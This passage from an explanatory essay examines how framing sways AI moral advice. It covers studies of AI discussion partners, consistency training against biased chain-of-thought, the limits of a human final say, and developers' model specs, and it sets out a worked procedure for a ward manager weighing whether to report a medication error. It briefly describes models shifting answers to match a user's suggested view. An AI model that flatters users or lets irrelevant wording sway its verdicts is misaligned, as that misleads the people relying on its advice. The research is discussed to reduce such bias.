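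Opposition alone does not seem to improve reasoning. In the group discussions that Jin and colleagues studied, students with the contrarian AI averaged 0.77 for reasoning, and students in all-human groups averaged 0.76. Students with the supportive AI averaged 0.86, but the size of this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval for the effect ran from 0.01 to 0.18.

The largest test is *Beyond argumentation*, which reports two experiments on contested US policies with 5,000 participants in total. An AI asked some people to explain the arguments for their positions, while others received help with grammar or did another control task. The questioning moderated extreme views on gun regulation. In the second experiment, which included abortion and voter identification, people with extreme views also gave more to causes associated with the other side. The conversations led people to consider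 more perspectives but did not improve the quality of their arguments. Only some of the effects remained after a month.

A more moderate view is better only if the extreme view was wrong, and neither experiment tested whether people became less sensitive to wording. Participants felt as much in control as the comparison groups did, but this is weak evidence that the AI did not steer them, because people often underestimate how much advice affects them.

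### Training models to ignore irrelevant wording

Developers could reduce framing effects before anyone asks a question. They would take a case *x* and a version *x*′ that differs only in irrelevant wording, and train the model to minimise

error on known answers + *λ* · difference between its answers to *x* and *x*′,

where *λ* sets how much consistency matters. Chua and colleagues (2024) tested a related method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason in the same way whether or not a prompt contained a biasing feature, such as the user's suggested answer. Training on one bias reduced that kind of biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks and reduced other biases by an average of 37%.

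Applying this to ethics is harder because someone must first decide which differences are irrelevant. If the training pairs treat "this isn't the first time" as mere wording, the model learns to ignore a pattern of errors. Without known answers, only the second part of the formula remains, and a model can satisfy it fully by giving the same verdict on every case. Developers would therefore also need pairs in which a change to a relevant fact should change the verdict. Even a perfectly consistent model could not restore facts that the manager left out, and would not change how framing affects her own judgement.

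### Whether a human final say is enough

Keeping a person in charge means somebody is accountable and can refuse bad advice, but it does little to protect the decision from framing effects. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, all 1,269 people included in the analysis made the final moral judgement themselves, and the advice still influenced them.

A result from Campagner and colleagues shows that giving a person the final say does little to guarantee accuracy. Suppose a person and an AI each answer a yes/no question correctly more than half the time, whichever answer is right, and their errors are independent. The person keeps any answer they share and chooses when they disagree. Both are right in more than 25% of cases (½ × ½). In the worst case, the person chooses wrongly every time they disagree, so the final decision is only guaranteed to be right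 more than 25% of the time, even though each alone is right more than half the time.

People will usually do much better than this minimum. But how much they gain over following one party depends on how well they choose between the two answers, not on their authority to choose. The other measures are needed because they may choose badly.

### The objection to presenting both sides

An adviser that always presents both sides may withhold what the user needs. The manager already knows there are reasons to protect the nurse and reasons to protect patients. If she asked whether to falsify the patient's chart, a balanced list would wrongly suggest that the question was open. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

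This is a good objection to constant neutrality, but an adviser can test a verdict under several frames without always staying neutral. If the verdict stays the same under opposed frames, the adviser can state it, give the main reason and say which fact would change it. If the verdict changes, the adviser can warn the user and explain what the disagreement depends on. The user needs to see the reason even when the verdict is stable, because a stable verdict can still be wrong.

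Advice designed to challenge firm views may reach fewer of the people who hold them. In an exploratory analysis, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* found that participants with the strongest preferences between competing values declined to consult any AI adviser in 17% of choices, compared with 5% for those with the weakest preferences.

### What developers' rules say

Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times in 2025, describe how the companies want their models to behave. On contested moral questions, both companies prefer that a model explain the main views fairly rather than promote its own. They also want models to avoid flattery and let users reach their own conclusions.

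Anthropic wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, partly because Claude talks to so many people that it could have an outsized influence on what they believe. It also wants Claude to avoid false balance and deliberate vagueness, and to give frank advice on personal matters. Claude is meant to be reticent about its own opinions mainly on divisive public questions, such as the ethics of abortion, so the ward manager could reasonably expect a recommendation.

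OpenAI's document addresses wording more directly, saying that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that a model should not change its position just to agree with her. On subjective questions, the model can explain its assumptions and reasoning. The rule about phrasing would therefore cover what the hospital's policy requires, but it might not cover whether the manager should report the nurse.

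Neither document sets a limit on how often a model's moral verdicts may change when a question is reworded in irrelevant ways. Both state what the companies intend, so tests such as Huang's are still needed to find out what the models do.

### A procedure for the ward manager

The manager can combine several of these measures. Nobody has tested the full procedure. It would be excessive for a minor question, but it suits an important decision where the options seem closely balanced.

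1. **Deal with anything urgent.** She checks whether the patient needs monitoring or treatment. This should not wait for a chatbot.
2. **Record her own view.** She writes that there is a 35% chance that reporting is right, gives her reasons, and notes that she would change her mind if another nurse could easily make the same mistake.
3. **Establish the facts.** She reads the hospital's policy and asks the nurse what happened. If the policy requires a report of every medication error, she should normally report it, and the remaining question is how to do so fairly.
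4. **Write a neutral summary.** "A conscientious nurse made a small slip" becomes "A nurse gave the wrong dose. The patient has shown no ill effects. Two drugs on the ward have similar labels. I don't know whether this contributed."
5. **Ask under opposed frames.** She gives the summary to two models, using a new conversation for each question and naming both options every time.
6. **Look for the source of any disagreement.** She compares the reasons, checks the facts they depend on and asks again if those facts change.
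7. **Compare the result with her first view.** If she has moved, she should be able to name the fact or argument that moved her.

Suppose that the policy leaves the decision to her and the models reply as follows.

| Question | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Should I report the error? | Speak privately | Report |
| Would it be wrong to stay silent? | Report | Report |
| Should I deal with this privately? | Speak privately | Speak privately |
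| Should the manager in this case report the error? | Report | Report |

Five of the eight replies favour reporting, but another set of questions could have produced a different count. The reasons are more useful than the count because the manager can check the assumptions behind them. In this example, the replies that favour a private word assume that the nurse was careless, and those that favour reporting assume that the labels caused the error. If the nurse picked up the wrong drug because the labels look alike, other patients are at risk and the case for reporting is much stronger.

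Because she asks all four questions, the advice no longer depends on which one she thought of first. The summary could still be slanted, so she might ask the nurse or a colleague to check it.

### When the verdicts still differ

If the labels are irrelevant and the models still disagree, the manager should first look for an option that meets the main concerns on both sides. She might be able to report the error without naming the nurse, or ask the hospital's patient-safety lead for confidential advice.

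If she has to choose, she can consider which mistake would be worse. Let *q* be the probability that reporting is right, *S* the cost of wrongly staying silent and *R* the cost of wrongly reporting. Reporting has the lower expected cost when

*q* > *R* / (*R* + *S*).

If wrongly staying silent would be three times as bad as wrongly reporting, she should report whenever *q* is above 25%. Suppose that her own estimate and the models' replies suggest anything from 35% to 70%, depending on the wording. The verdicts differ, but every estimate is above 25%, so she should report. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and the wording could still change the decision. How much worse one mistake is than the other is a moral judgement, so she should set the ratio before she sees the replies and check whether a modest change to it would reverse the result.

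A hospital that faces many such cases could set a rule in advance. Campagner and colleagues describe two simple ones, which are to act if either party recommends it or to act only if both do. Suppose that a manager and an AI each recognise 80% of the errors that should be reported and wrongly flag 30% of the rest. If their mistakes are independent, the rules work out like this:

| Rule | Errors rightly reported | Errors wrongly reported |
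|---|---|---|
| Report if either recommends it | 96% | 51% |
| Report only if both recommend it | 64% | 9% |

The first rule suits a hospital that fears missed hazards more than unnecessary reports. Shared wording makes mistakes less independent, so both rules would change the results less than they do in the table.

If the decision still depends on wording, the manager should take it to someone who has the authority to decide and access to other information, such as the patient-safety lead. She should hand over the summary but withhold the models' verdicts and her own leaning until that person has formed a view. If a careful colleague also finds the case evenly balanced, either choice may be permissible. The manager can then choose one, record her reasons and treat the next similar case the same way, whoever the nurse is.
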